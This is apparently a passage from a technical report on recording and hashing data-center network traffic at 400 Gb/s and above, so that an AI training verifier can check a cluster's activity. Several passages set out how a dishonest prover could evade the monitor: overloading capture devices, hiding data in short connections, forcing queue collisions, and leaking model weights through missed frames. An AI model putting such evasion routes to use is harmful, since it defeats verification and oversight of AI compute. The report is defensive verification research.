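*You get PADDING, everybody gets PADDING! You get privacy?* (2022) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of 150 websites someone was visiting over an encrypted connection. With complete packet records, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.8%. The researchers then gave it only summaries of each flow, based on fewer and fewer packets:

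| Packets used | Surges found | F1 score for websites |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 19 | 66.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 41.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 16.8% |

Sampling may work better on a 400 Gb/s link than it did in these results, because the error depends on how many frames the device records rather than on their share of the total. The backbone link averaged only 207 Mb/s, while a 1-in-1,000 sample of a full 400 Gb/s link is about 400 Mb/s, almost twice the backbone link's entire traffic. Web pages are also small. The median complete record of a visit took up 312 kilobytes, while one gradient exchange in the earlier example fills almost five million frames.

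Mai and colleagues also explain that the detector missed surges because sampling added noise to the counts, though this noise caused no false alarms. If a count has mean λ and variance σ², sampling with probability *p* gives a count with variance *p*²σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)λ. The second term is the sampling noise, and it made up almost 80% of the total variance with 1-in-1,000 sampling.

Sampling whole flows instead of packets worked better. With samples containing as many flows as the three packet samples, the detector found 21, 18 and 13 surges. But most of those surges consisted of many small flows. A training job has a few very large flows, so a verifier who sampled a small share of flows could miss the job on a given link entirely.

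Scattered drops of a few percent do little harm in the available experiments:

- *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024) describes a system that recognizes VPN traffic. The researchers made it ignore between 1% and 80% of packets at random and saw noticeable effects only above 10%. The errors were missed detections, not false alarms.
- In *Traffic Confirmation Attacks Despite Noise* (2016), an attacker tried to match traffic seen at one point in a network with traffic seen at another. With 10% of packets missing, the attacker still matched over 80% of flows, with 2% false matches.
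- Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found that losing 5% of packets lowered the score of a classifier for encrypted traffic by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sharma and colleagues found a much bigger problem in how researchers test such classifiers. Their own model's score fell from 0.992 to 0.567 when its training and test data could no longer come from the same recordings, because it had partly learned to recognize the recordings. A verifier should therefore test a detector on jobs and clusters it wasn't trained on, and would probably learn more from that than from removing the last 1% of frame loss.

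None of these experiments used traffic from AI clusters, and none reports dropping packets mainly at traffic peaks. The OpenVPN researchers avoided that problem in their live test by analyzing only 12.5% of flows. Their server couldn't process all the traffic it received, and sampling kept unplanned losses under 3%. A verifier with an overloaded device should also sample flows, because a smaller random sample is more useful than a larger record that is missing the peaks.

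### When one missing frame spoils the whole message

As with the grouped hashes at the edge, one missing frame invalidates a hash that covers a whole message. When each frame goes missing independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *m* frames survive is:

(1 − *p*)^*m*

A 16 MiB chunk from the earlier ring all-reduce fills 4,096 frames. The table shows the share of messages with at least one frame missing:

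| Message | Frames | 1 in a million missing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of output frames at the edge | 150 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Chunk in a ring all-reduce (16 MiB) | 4,096 | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |
| Activation transfer (268 MB) | 65,536 | 6.3% | 48% | 99.9% |

At the edge, 0.015% is enough to give an honest prover a 38% chance of failing at least one check because of a missing frame, if the verifier makes the 3,200 checks mentioned earlier. Keeping that chance below 1% would require the device to miss no more than about one frame in 50 million.

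Drops at traffic peaks do less harm here than scattered drops because they affect fewer messages. If one frame in 10,000 is lost on average, always in runs of 1,000, only about 0.05% of the 16 MiB chunks lose anything, compared with 34% if the losses are scattered. The same drops would be worse for measuring bursts.

The simplest way to limit the damage from a lost frame is to hash each frame separately, as Amodo Design's prototype does. If one frame is missing, the verifier can still check the other 4,095 hashes in the chunk. The device should store each frame's sequence number with its hash so that the verifier knows which part of the chunk is missing.

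This produces 4,096 times as many hashes, and each has to be long enough that two different frames don't get the same one by accident. Amodo Design uses a standard approximation in which the first collision occurs after about √(π*N*/2) hashes, where *N* is the number of possible values. For 64-bit hashes this is 5.4 billion, and a full link would produce that many in one direction in under eight minutes. With 128-bit hashes, the first collision would take about 61,000 years. At 16 bytes each, the hashes add up to 192 megabytes per second, or 0.4% of the traffic.

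Hashing each frame separately is less suitable at the edge, where a frame may hold a single token that the verifier could guess. The device could instead keep hashing groups of frames and report which frames it missed. The prover would then leave out those frames when rebuilding the hash.

If the device keeps the data itself, as Cankaya suggests for samples of tensors, a missing frame matters even less. A 16 MiB chunk holds 8.4 million two-byte numbers, and one frame contains only 2,048 of them, so the verifier can still compare the rest.

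### Telling capture loss from network loss

A frame can be missing from the record because the capture device missed it or because the network lost it before it reached the tap. Only the first is a fault in the record. The verifier can usually tell which happened from the sequence numbers in RoCE frames.

Suppose the record of one connection contains frames 101, 102, 104 and 105. What happens next shows where frame 103 went:

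- If the receiver acknowledges frame 105 and the sender never resends 103, the receiver must have received it. The capture device missed it.
- If the receiver reports 103 missing and the sender resends everything from 103 onward, the network probably lost the frame before it reached the tap.

If the record contains frame 103 and the sender still resends it, the network probably lost it after the tap.

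*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents a SmartNIC design that reads the connection number and sequence number from each header and compares the sequence number with the next one expected on that connection. Normal network cards need this check to detect lost and repeated frames. A capture device could keep the same table of expected sequence numbers but record the gaps instead of rejecting frames.

The verifier has to record both directions, because acknowledgements travel the opposite way from the data. *Revisiting Network Support for RDMA* (2018) also explains that requests and their responses share one series of sequence numbers, which interferes with tracking losses. A number missing in one direction may belong to a frame in the other.

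The numbers also repeat after 16.8 million frames, because they are only 24 bits long (*NeVerMore*, 2022). One connection that fills a 400 Gb/s link would go through all of them in 1.4 seconds. If the capture device fails for longer than that, the verifier can't tell from the numbers alone how many frames it missed.

For shorter gaps, sequence numbers can replace the missing counts. If a device samples one frame in 1,000 and records sequence numbers 5,000 and 6,100 from the same connection, the sender sent 1,100 frames between them, not counting any it resent. This would give the verifier much more accurate message sizes than counting the sampled frames.

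Zeek, an open-source network monitor, uses a similar method for TCP. According to its documentation, Zeek's capture-loss script counts acknowledgements for data that the monitor never saw. An example in *capture_loss.log and reporter.log* shows 41 of these among 9,944 acknowledgements in 15 minutes, which Zeek reports as 0.41% loss.

This can reveal losses that the capture server's own counters miss. According to Zeek's documentation, a switch may drop packets while copying them to the monitor. In the Zeek community forum post *Regarding bro capture_loss*, Maji described a server that reported no dropped packets while Zeek estimated that over 40% were missing. Maji suspected that they were lost before reaching the server. A passive tap avoids this problem because no switch has to copy the traffic, but weak light can cause similar losses.

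Drop counters are still necessary, because a sequence number reveals a gap only if the device records another frame from the same connection. A prover could overload the device, open a new connection, send hidden data and close the connection before the device recovers. The recorded sequence numbers would show no gap, but a counter placed before the overloaded buffer would show how many frames the device dropped. The prover could also hide the sequence numbers by encrypting the headers that contain them.

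Byte counts from both ends of the link provide another check. If the sender's network card counts 3,000 gigabytes in a minute and the capture device counts 2,997, the device has missed about 0.1%. The two readings don't have to be exactly simultaneous, because a difference of one millisecond on a full link adds or removes only 50 megabytes, or 0.002% of that total. But a verifier who doesn't trust the prover's network cards would need a second tap at the sender's end.

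Network congestion counters are also useful. *SAKURAONE* reports that its researchers hadn't collected the switches' pause counters, so they couldn't tell whether congestion had limited the bandwidth they measured. Without these counters, a verifier might mistake a congested network for a capture device that flattens bursts, or the reverse.

### Why the loss has to be counted

If the verifier knows how many frames are missing and when they passed, it can correct the traffic volumes and exclude damaged hashes before choosing what to check. This prevents an honest prover from failing a check because of a device fault, and stops a dishonest one from blaming a mismatch on a fault that was never recorded.

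The verifier also needs a count of missing frames to work out the most data the prover could have hidden. If one frame in 10,000 is missing from the record of a full 400 Gb/s link, the missing frames could carry only 40 megabits per second, even if the prover chose every one. At that rate, the 19.7-gigabyte gradient exchange would take over an hour instead of 0.39 seconds, so this much loss would be acceptable on the compute fabric.

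The same loss would be dangerous at the edge of the data center, because it would allow a leak as fast as the worst case for inexact reruns described earlier, fast enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model within days. Smuggling out the same model would take almost eight months if one frame in a million were missing, and more than 600 years if one in a billion were.

The edge is also where the verifier can avoid this kind of loss. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose sits in the path of the traffic and holds each frame before sending it on, so the designers could make it release only frames it has already hashed. If the gateway ran out of memory, unhashed frames would never leave the building, and the sender would have to resend them.

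## What cards and servers capture at 400 Gb/s

Most frame loss from overload depends on how fast a device can move frames from the fiber into a server's memory. An ordinary network card leaves most of that work to the server's processor, while a capture card does much of it in an FPGA.

### Several frames in one clock cycle

An FPGA has a much slower clock than a processor core, so it has to handle a lot of data in each cycle. CESNET, the Czech research and education network, has developed FPGA cards to monitor its own links. Kondys explains in *Network Development Kit (NDK)* that CESNET's 400 Gb/s design moves data inside the chip over a 2,048-bit bus at about 200 million cycles per second. That gives 409.6 Gb/s, slightly more than the link can deliver.

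The 2,048 bits (256 bytes) that move in one cycle are called a word, which can hold four of the smallest frames. When a 400 Gb/s link carries only these frames, about three arrive per cycle on average, and CESNET (2022) says up to four can arrive at once.

The standard buses in FPGA designs start every frame in a new word, so they carry at most one frame per cycle. At 200 MHz that is 200 million frames a second, about a third of the 595 million that can arrive. The card would slowly fall behind even with large frames. A RoCE frame with 4,096 bytes of data fills 16 words and a small part of a 17th, which takes 85 ns, but on a full link another frame arrives every 83.6 ns. CESNET's bus avoids this by letting several frames share a word.

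Kondys, in a follow-up talk also titled *Network Development Kit (NDK)*, and the FETA project's *FETA Probe*, which describes a monitoring device built on CESNET's design, explain what happens to a frame on the card:

1. The card timestamps the frame and holds it in a small memory on the chip.
2. A parser reads the headers. It is a chain of small circuits, one for each kind of header (Ethernet, IP and so on). Each circuit extracts the fields it was built for, then passes on the type and position of the next header. A chain accepts only one frame per cycle, so a 400 Gb/s card needs several chains side by side.
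3. A filter compares the headers with a list of rules and decides whether to keep the frame, discard it or cut it short.
4. The card calculates a short number from the addresses and ports and looks it up in a table that assigns the frame to a queue. Each queue normally belongs to one processor core.
5. A direct memory access (DMA) engine writes the frame into the server's memory without involving the processor, along with details such as its length and timestamp.

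Handling several frames per cycle takes up a lot of the chip. The FETA project's *Results and deployment* reports that the 400 Gb/s version of the device uses 66% of the logic on a large Intel FPGA, more than twice as much logic as a version with two 100 Gb/s ports.

### The limit between the card and the server

The DMA engine sends the frames over PCIe, which is often slower than the card's network ports. A full-size slot has 16 lanes, written x16, and each recent generation of PCIe doubles the speed of a lane. A fourth-generation (Gen4) x16 slot carries 256 Gb/s. Two bits in every 130 are line coding, which leaves 252 Gb/s. PCIe packet headers use some of that, as do the messages the card and the server exchange about where the frames should go.

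CESNET met the same problem two generations ago. CESNET (2015) explained that a Gen3 x16 slot, nominally 128 Gb/s, could carry little more traffic than a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. *Live Demonstration of FPGA Based Networking* (2018) also puts the usable rate at slightly above 100 Gb/s.

For Gen4, Liu, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming from FPGAs*, measured 200 to 211 Gb/s between a server's memory and two models of GPU. Napatech, a Danish maker of capture cards, states 220 Gb/s for its Gen4 card. If the same share of the nominal speed is usable in Gen5, a slot should carry between 400 and 440 Gb/s:

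| PCIe with 16 lanes | After line coding | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Gen3 | 126 Gb/s | Slightly over 100 Gb/s |
| Gen4 | 252 Gb/s | 200 to 220 Gb/s |
| Gen5 | 504 Gb/s | 400 to 440 Gb/s (estimate) |

A full 400 Gb/s link of RoCE frames with 4,096 bytes of data each carries 398 Gb/s, excluding preambles and the gaps between frames, so a PCIe Gen5 slot has just enough bandwidth. Hynek is more optimistic in *Novinky a plány v monitorování sítí*, a CESNET talk on network monitoring, and puts Gen5 at about 500 Gb/s. But a developer of another 400 Gb/s card told SemiWiki that "we needed every bit of PCIe performance we could get", including all 16 lanes of Gen5.

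One Gen5 PCIe slot can carry the traffic from only one direction of a full 400 Gb/s link, so recording both directions takes two slots. PCIe's bandwidth from the server to the card doesn't help, because captured data moves from the card to the server.

CESNET's *2x400GE FPGA card*, a call for bids from October 2025, specifies two 400 Gb/s ports but only one PCIe Gen5 x16 connection to the server. Such a card could receive both directions of a link, but at full load it would have to discard, shorten or summarize about half the traffic.

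A card can also use two slots at once. The 2018 card reached 200 Gb/s through two Gen3 slots. In a server with two processors, a card that uses two slots can also write directly to each processor's memory, so the data doesn't have to cross the connection between the processors. CESNET designed its 400 Gb/s card to use two Gen4 slots because no commercial server supported Gen5 when it announced the card in February 2022.

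### CESNET's capture system

CESNET developed that card with the French company reflex ces. The card has one 400 Gb/s port and an Intel Agilex FPGA. In the master's thesis *Implementation of Digital Circuit for High-Speed Network Communication in FPGA*, Kondys (2022) built the circuit that receives the Ethernet frames. The circuit reached 400 Gb/s in hardware tests.

Moving the frames into the server is a separate step. Kondys's first talk cites a 2022 conference demonstration in Belfast, where Cabal and colleagues showed 400 Gb/s packet capture. They used CESNET's Network Development Kit, a set of ready-made circuits and software for FPGA cards. CESNET reports in *Network Development Kit* that the kit's DMA engine has also reached 400 Gb/s on an Intel development board. The kit includes a program that writes captured frames to standard capture files, one per queue.

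CESNET's *Performance report* describes tests in which the FPGA generates the frames itself and sends them to the queues in turn, so every queue gets an equal share. This is a good test of the DMA engine and the PCIe connection, but it leaves out the fiber, the error correction and the uneven load of real traffic. CESNET calls the results indicative because they depend heavily on the server.

The 400 Gb/s engine is also closed-source. CESNET rates the open-source alternative at no more than 100 Gb/s, though its delay is shorter, about 1 microsecond instead of 20. The longer delay is harmless because the card has already timestamped the frame. The closed source code could be a bigger problem for a verifier, since Cankaya wants both sides to be able to inspect a tap's logic. The parties would have to license the source code or write their own engine.

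Hynek reports that CESNET's everyday monitoring servers, typically ordinary Dell machines with two processors and FPGA cards, process 175 Gb/s without loss. They summarize the traffic instead of storing it. Hynek says the main problem at 400 Gb/s is getting the data from the card to the processor.

### Counting connections on the card

CESNET's approach is to send less data to the server. The FETA project's *HW Acceleration* reports that the useful features of each packet take up 32 to 64 bytes, about a tenth of the original data in an average network. This reduces 400 Gb/s of packets to 40 Gb/s of features, and combining the features of all packets in a connection reduces it further to about 1 Gb/s. Training traffic would shrink even more because its frames are larger. With 64 bytes of features per frame, a full link of RoCE frames would produce 6 Gb/s of features before combining.

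To combine them, the card needs a record for every active connection and must update the right one each time a frame arrives. The FETA project's *Connection Tracking Table* explains how a single FPGA does this at 400 Gb/s. The records, potentially tens of millions, are stored in memory chips outside the FPGA. For each frame, the FPGA finds the connection's record, updates it and writes it back. A small cache on the FPGA keeps the records of recent connections, which avoids many accesses to the slower memory.

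Frames from one connection can arrive faster than the table can fetch that connection's record. The table therefore keeps a queue for each connection, so it can update each record in the order the frames arrived while it processes other connections.

FETA tested the table with artificial traffic modeled on seven recordings of real networks, some with many small connections and others with a few very large ones. The table processed all the traffic at full link speed in every test. The delay averaged 0.3 to 0.9 microseconds and occasionally reached 2 microseconds when the memory chips refreshed their contents.

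In the researchers' test with a few very heavy connections, the table also reduced packet loss in the software that collects the results. The software missed 5.17% of 1.42 billion packets when it processed everything itself. When the card tracked the connections, the loss fell to 89,240 packets, or about 6 in 100,000.

This is a good result for counting traffic, but it doesn't show that the card can record that traffic. The table saves work by sending the software only a summary of the heaviest connections, once a second. A verifier who wanted only volume and timing could use such a device, but would have to reprogram the card to report more often for the 100-millisecond bins in the earlier example. The 400 Gb/s version has run only in the laboratory, while CESNET has tried the version with two 100 Gb/s ports on its live network.

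### Streaming into GPU memory

Radio astronomers have a problem similar to a verifier's. Their telescopes send data one way over a dedicated network, usually with no way to re-request lost packets, and often produce too much data to store. Liu and colleagues therefore tested how fast they could move data from an FPGA into GPU memory for immediate processing.

In their system, the FPGA sends the data and an ordinary 400 Gb/s NVIDIA network card receives it. The FPGA's bus is 1,024 bits wide, half the width of CESNET's, but runs nearly twice as fast, at 390.625 MHz. The network card sits in a Gen5 slot and writes the packets into the server's main memory. Software then copies them to two GPUs, each with a Gen4 connection. Every packet contains a counter, so the software can detect missing packets.

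The system received 362 Gb/s and lost packets only while starting up. The GPUs may have limited the rate, because one GPU took in about 180 Gb/s and two took in twice that. The result also depends on the packets being large, about 8 kilobytes each, so that only 5.4 million arrived per second. A full link would carry more than twice as many 4,096-byte RoCE frames per second, or more than 100 times as many frames of the smallest size.

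Copying 400 Gb/s of traffic through main memory takes 800 Gb/s of memory bandwidth, because every byte crosses the memory connection once on the way in and once on the way out. The researchers measured slightly more than 1,000 Gb/s on their server, which has eight memory channels.

The researchers expected to do better by sending packets directly from the network card to the GPUs, using NVIDIA's GPUDirect. The two GPUs together received only 180 Gb/s this way, half as much as before. With two network cards, the total rose to 276 Gb/s. The researchers suspect that the configuration and the available PCIe lanes limited the rate, so this is probably not a fundamental limit. But a verifier who bought the parts based on their specifications could have lost more than half the traffic.

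### What manufacturers promise

Napatech's NT400D13 has two 200 Gb/s ports. *NT400D13 SmartNIC*, a listing from Altera, which makes the card's FPGA, advertises 400 Gb/s of processing on the card. But the card connects to the server through a PCIe Gen4 x16 slot, and Napatech's *NT400D13 PCIe4 SmartNIC with Link-Capture™ Software* advertises full capture at 200 Gb/s. The remaining capacity is useful only if the card filters or summarizes traffic before sending it to the server.

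The card can't tap a 400 Gb/s link because neither port accepts that speed. On a 200 Gb/s link, it could record one direction at full load, or both directions if their loads averaged no more than about half of capacity. Within these limits, Napatech promises no loss "under all conditions" for packets from 64 to 10,000 bytes.

The card that CESNET developed is also on sale. reflex ces' *XpressSX AGI-FH400G* lists lossless processing at up to 400 Gb/s and up to 512 queues. Its timestamps advance in steps of 2.5 ns, which is longer than the time between the smallest frames. DYNANIC's *Complete FPGA-based SmartNIC solution*, a brochure for software that runs on the card, advertises transfers into the server's memory at the full 400 Gb/s. It also identifies PCIe transfers as the only bottleneck, so it is doubtful that the card can sustain the full rate for every frame size.

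Complete monitoring products are only now reaching 400 Gb/s. Tarre (2026) reports in *ExtraHop launches 400 Gbps sensor for RevealX platform* that the security company launched the sensor in August. ExtraHop says its platform is now the first of its kind to analyze all of a data center's traffic at that speed. This claim doesn't imply lossless capture, because a sensor can analyze traffic for signs of an attack without recording every frame.

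The figures so far come from different kinds of evidence:

| System | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CESNET DMA engine | 400 Gb/s into server memory | Demonstration reported by the developer |
| CESNET monitoring servers | 175 Gb/s without loss, summaries only | Operator's statement about servers in use |
| FETA project connection table | 400 Gb/s counted on the card | Measured in the laboratory by the developers |
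| Radio astronomy system of Liu and colleagues | 362 Gb/s without loss, 8-kilobyte packets | Measured by the developers |
| Napatech NT400D13 | 200 Gb/s without loss | Maker's statement |
| DYNANIC software on the reflex ces card | 400 Gb/s into server memory | Maker's statement |
| ExtraHop sensor | 400 Gb/s analyzed | Maker's statement |

### Hashing every frame on a server

Amodo Design's experiment comes closest to what a verifier would need, because the firm tried to hash all the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link. It tested two kinds of hardware: a server with a 32-core AMD processor, and NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a SmartNIC with 16 small processor cores and its own encryption circuits.

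Amodo Design first measured hashing alone, using data already in the server's memory. It compared three main algorithms: BLAKE3, a general-purpose cryptographic hash, and AES-GMAC and SipHash, which combine the data with a secret key. With all 64 threads (two per core), the fastest version of SipHash that produces a long enough hash exceeded 400 Gb/s at every frame size. BLAKE3 exceeded that rate only for inputs above about 4 kilobytes.

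The BlueField-3's processor cores were too slow with every algorithm. Its encryption circuits can calculate AES-GMAC, but they leveled off at about 162 Gb/s whatever the frame size because, as in the radio astronomy system, the data crosses memory twice. The circuits read each frame from memory, calculate the hash and write the whole frame back with the result, so hashing 162 Gb/s moves about 324 Gb/s through the card's memory.

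NVIDIA claims 400 Gb/s for these circuits, but only when they process frames passing through the card. In that mode the software learns whether a frame passed the check but never receives the hash. The calculation also includes a sequence number, so two identical frames would produce different hashes. The circuits were built for encrypted connections, and a verifier can't easily repurpose them.

Amodo Design then tested the server with real frames. A second machine generated the traffic, and the BlueField-3, now acting as an ordinary network card, passed it to the server. The software used DPDK, a toolkit that lets a program fetch frames directly from the card without going through the operating system. The firm compared how much traffic the server hashed with how much the card had received in a separate run:

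| Frame size | AES-GMAC | SipHash | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 128 and 512 bytes | Fell behind | Fell behind | Fell behind |
| 1,500 bytes | Kept up with 63 threads | Kept up with 48 threads | Fell behind |
| 4,096 bytes | Kept up with 16 threads | Kept up with 32 threads | Fell behind |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up | Kept up |

The server could therefore hash the large frames that dominate training at the full link rate, and with AES-GMAC it had cores left over at 4,096 bytes. It couldn't keep up with 64-byte frames, even though the generator could only send them at far below 400 Gb/s. Most of the time goes into fetching each frame and setting up the calculation rather than the hashing itself, since SipHash had been fast enough in the first test. At 400 Gb/s, the 32 cores would have about 200 clock cycles between them for each 64-byte frame. Amodo Design thinks a server with 64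 physical cores might keep up with 512-byte frames.

The comparison would reveal a server that missed several percent of the frames, but probably not one that missed one in 10,000. Even that loss rate is enough to spoil many hashes of whole messages.

The choice of hash algorithm also affects security. AES-GMAC and SipHash protect the record only as long as the prover doesn't know the key. Anyone who knows an AES-GMAC key can construct false data that matches an existing hash. But in the gateway scheme, the prover needs the key to recalculate every hash. BLAKE3 would avoid this conflict because it needs no secret key, but it kept up only when frames were 9,000 bytes.

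Space is another obstacle. Amodo Design points out that this approach needs a server about two rack units high for every link. Each server in the test handled only one direction, so capturing both directions of the 256 links in the unit described earlier would take 512 capture servers to monitor 32 servers. The capture servers would fill about 25 standard racks.

Hashing on an FPGA would avoid most of these problems. The card would send the server only the 16-byte hashes, which come to at most 76 Gb/s (when every frame is the smallest size), and even a Gen3 slot could carry that. Cankaya estimates that hashing would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, which suggests that one chip could handle it. Amodo Design plans to explore this option.

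### When a few connections fill single queues

All of these server results depend on spreading the frames evenly over the queues. Amodo Design made its generator vary the source addresses because otherwise every frame would have gone to the same queue and a single core would have had to process them all. The firm doesn't know whether real AI traffic is varied enough to spread evenly.

AI cluster traffic may well be spread unevenly across a card's queues. A card normally picks the queue from the addresses and ports, which stay the same for all frames of a connection. This keeps related frames together and in order, and it works well on the internet, where a fast link carries many thousands of connections at once. But in a ring all-reduce, each accelerator receives data from only one other. If that data travels over one connection, a 400 Gb/s burst goes into one queue, however many queues the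 card has.

In Amodo Design's test with 4,096-byte frames, 16 threads were just enough to run AES-GMAC at 400 Gb/s, so each core could hash about 25 Gb/s. If one core received the whole burst, it would drop about 94% of the traffic that arrived after its queue filled, while the other 31 cores would be idle.

Dividing the data over more connections helps less than expected. With eight equal connections, each carries 50 Gb/s, still twice what a core can handle. The card assigns connections to queues roughly at random, so with 32 queues there is a 61% chance that at least two of the eight will share one. FETA reports losses of this kind when a few heavy connections overloaded its software.

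A dishonest prover could exploit the problem by choosing addresses and ports that the card assigns to the same queue. The verifier could keep the assignment rule secret, but that wouldn't help against one large connection.

The simplest solution is to send frames to the queues in turn, as CESNET does in its throughput tests. An FPGA card can do this with any traffic. Frames from the same connection then go to different cores, but this doesn't matter if the card numbers the frames and the software hashes each one separately. If one hash has to cover a whole message, a single core needs all of that message's frames, and the problem returns.

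### InfiniBand

Some AI clusters use InfiniBand instead of Ethernet for their compute fabric. InfiniBand has its own frame format and its own rules for controlling a link. RoCE uses part of InfiniBand but sends data in Ethernet frames, so a device that can capture RoCE can't necessarily capture InfiniBand.

None of the systems in this section has recorded InfiniBand traffic. CESNET's kit and card receive Ethernet, and Napatech lists only Ethernet formats and the protocols that run over them. The radio astronomers used programming tools originally developed for InfiniBand, but their data traveled over Ethernet.

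The BlueField-3 comes closest to capturing InfiniBand, because it can also work as a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card, but Amodo Design used it only with Ethernet frames. An InfiniBand card may not be able to capture traffic passively from a tap, since it normally has to exchange messages with the other end before it receives any data. A verifier could program an FPGA to decode the signal without that exchange, but would first have to develop and test a new receiver.

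## Burst buffers, disks and capture at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s

A capture card can record a burst that arrives faster than its PCIe slot can carry it, as long as the card has enough memory to hold the surplus until the network link is idle. This suits training traffic because accelerators spend much of each training step computing rather than sending data.

### How long a buffer lasts

A device with a burst buffer records every frame if it meets two conditions:

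1. The average rate at which frames arrive is no higher than the drain rate, meaning the rate at which the device can pass them on.
2. No burst lasts longer than *B* / (*a* − *d*), where *B* is the size of the buffer, *a* is the arrival rate during the burst and *d* is the drain rate.

The formula assumes that the buffer is empty when a burst begins, so the average input rate has to stay below the drain rate over each cycle of bursts and pauses, not just over a whole day.

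Suppose a card has 16 GB of memory, receives 400 Gb/s and passes on 200 Gb/s. The other 200 Gb/s, or 25 GB per second, accumulates in memory, which fills in 0.64 seconds. These figures roughly match the Napatech card from the previous section when both of its 200 Gb/s ports are full. Altera lists 16 GB of usable memory on that card, though some of it may serve purposes other than buffering.

The 42-millisecond all-reduce described earlier, which combines 1 GiB of gradient across 64 accelerators, fits in such a buffer. The all-reduce sends 2.1 GB in one direction, and half of that leaves the card while the burst is still arriving, so the buffer has to hold only about 1.1 GB. It empties within another 42 milliseconds. The larger exchange of 19.7 GB, which takes 0.39 seconds, needs 9.8 GB of buffer and also fits.

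But short bursts can overload the card if they come too often. If the same all-reduce repeated every 60 milliseconds, the average rate would be about 280 Gb/s. The card would pass on only 1.5 GB of every 2.1 GB, and the buffer would fill in about 1.5 seconds.

A dishonest prover could break the first condition by keeping the link full. After 0.64 seconds, the card would have to drop half of what arrived. Ten times as much memory would only delay this to 6.4 seconds. A buffer therefore lets a slower card record an honest prover's traffic, but recording everything a dishonest prover might send requires draining the buffer at the link's full speed.

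The same calculation applies to the server's main memory. With 700 GB free, 400 Gb/s coming from the card and 200 Gb/s going to disk, the memory would fill in 28 seconds.

### Memory that is fast enough

The buffer's memory also has to be fast, because the card writes each frame and later reads it back. In the example, the card writes 400 Gb/s and reads 200 Gb/s at the same time, a total of 75 GB per second. The Napatech card has four channels of DDR4-2666 memory. Each channel makes 2,666 million 8-byte transfers per second, so the four together can move about 85 GB per second.

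That is barely enough. Memory chips lose some time to refreshing their contents and to switching between reading and writing. They also move data in pieces of 64 bytes, so a 64-byte frame stored with its timestamp takes up two pieces. Writing 595 million such frames a second would use 76 GB per second and leave almost no bandwidth for reading them back. The card can reduce this waste by packing frames together before writing them.

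At 800 Gb/s, writing the incoming frames to memory would alone take 100 GB per second, more than the memory's peak speed. The card would start dropping frames almost immediately, even though the buffer was nearly empty. The card could avoid this by sending some frames straight to the server and storing only the surplus. If 200 Gb/s bypassed the memory, the card would have to write 600 Gb/s, or 75 GB per second. The frames would reach the server out of order, so the card would have to number them first.

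High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips in the same package as the FPGA, is a better solution. AMD and Altera both sell FPGAs with 32 GB of HBM that can move about 820 GB per second, almost ten times as much as the four DDR4 channels. That is more than fast enough to write and read both directions of a full 800 Gb/s link.

HBM is much faster than DDR4 but not much larger, so capacity becomes the limit:

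| Traffic recorded, both directions | Arrival rate | Drain rate | 32 GB lasts | 1 GiB all-reduce needs | 19.7 GB exchange needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s link | 800 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 0.43 s | 3.2 GB | 29.5 GB |
| 800 Gb/s link | 1,600 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 0.21 s | 3.2 GB | 29.5 GB |
| 1.6 Tb/s link | 3,200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 0.09 s | 3.7 GB | 34.5 GB |

Faster links fill the buffer sooner, but they barely change the memory needed to capture a collective, because the accelerators send the same amount of data in less time. A buffer as large as the whole burst is enough at any link speed. For the 19.7 GB exchange, that is 39.4 GB for both directions.

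### Recording to disk

For long recordings, disk write speed usually determines how fast the burst buffer drains. Two manufacturers sell recorders that write 200 Gb/s, and a third claims 800 Gb/s.

FMADIO's *Think Bigger* announces two recorders that sustain 200 Gb/s and store 1.4 petabytes. FMADIO doesn't state the frame size or duration for that rate. The company also advertises keeping traffic for weeks or months, but at 200 Gb/s the disks would fill in 16 hours. They could hold 30 days of traffic only if it averaged 4.4 Gb/s or less.

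There is better evidence for a cPacket recorder, because the testing firm Tolly examined it in *cPacket cStor 200S Packet Capture & Analytics Observability Node*. cPacket sponsored the test, which used two 100 Gb/s ports and a mix of frame sizes. The recorder captured 66.9 million frames per second without loss, which implies an average frame of about 353 bytes. In one run, the engineers searched for 1,000 particular packets while the recorder kept capturing, and found them all. That run involved just over 40 billion packets, so it lasted about ten minutes.

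With no losses among 40 billion frames, the loss rate under those conditions was very probably below one in ten billion. That is far lower than the one in 50 million that an honest prover would need at the edge of the data center in the earlier example. The frame rate was more than five times that of a full 400 Gb/s link carrying RoCE frames with 4,096 bytes of data. The difficulty in recording such a link would be the number of bytes rather than frames.

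But Tolly's traffic came from at least 20,000 flows, which are easier to spread over processor cores than the few large connections an AI cluster may use.

GL Communications' *Duplex 400G Wirespeed Packet Capture and Extraction Solution for High-Speed Networks* claims the highest rate of writing to disk, 2 × 400 Gb/s, which would cover both directions of a full 400 Gb/s link. GL Communications' *Continuous 400 Gbps Packet Recording and Intelligent Traffic Analysis* (2026) repeats the claim and gives the rate as up to 6 terabytes a minute.

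The system needs two BlueField-3 cards, two 96-core processors and up to 20 solid-state drives. Each 400 Gb/s input needs its own processor. A portable version with two cards but only one processor records about 550 Gb/s in total.

GL Communications says it tested the system for hours with various frame sizes. The company describes the system's problems with very small frames as minor, but they would matter to a verifier. Each card handles at most 246 million frames a second, which is 41% of the rate on a link full of 64-byte frames, the smallest size. If a prover flooded the link with these frames, the card would lose the other 59%. If this were the only limit, the card could handle frames longer than about 180 bytes at full link speed.

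The test also split 800 Gb/s of traffic across four 400 Gb/s links. If the switch split it evenly, each link was only half full, so the test doesn't clearly show that the system can record both directions of a single full link.

| Recorder | Stated rate to disk | Frames in the test | Duration of the test | Disks full at that rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMADIO | 200 Gb/s | Not stated | Not stated | 16 hours |
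| cPacket, tested by Tolly | 200 Gb/s over two links | Mixed sizes, 353 bytes on average | About 10 minutes in one run | 2.6 hours |
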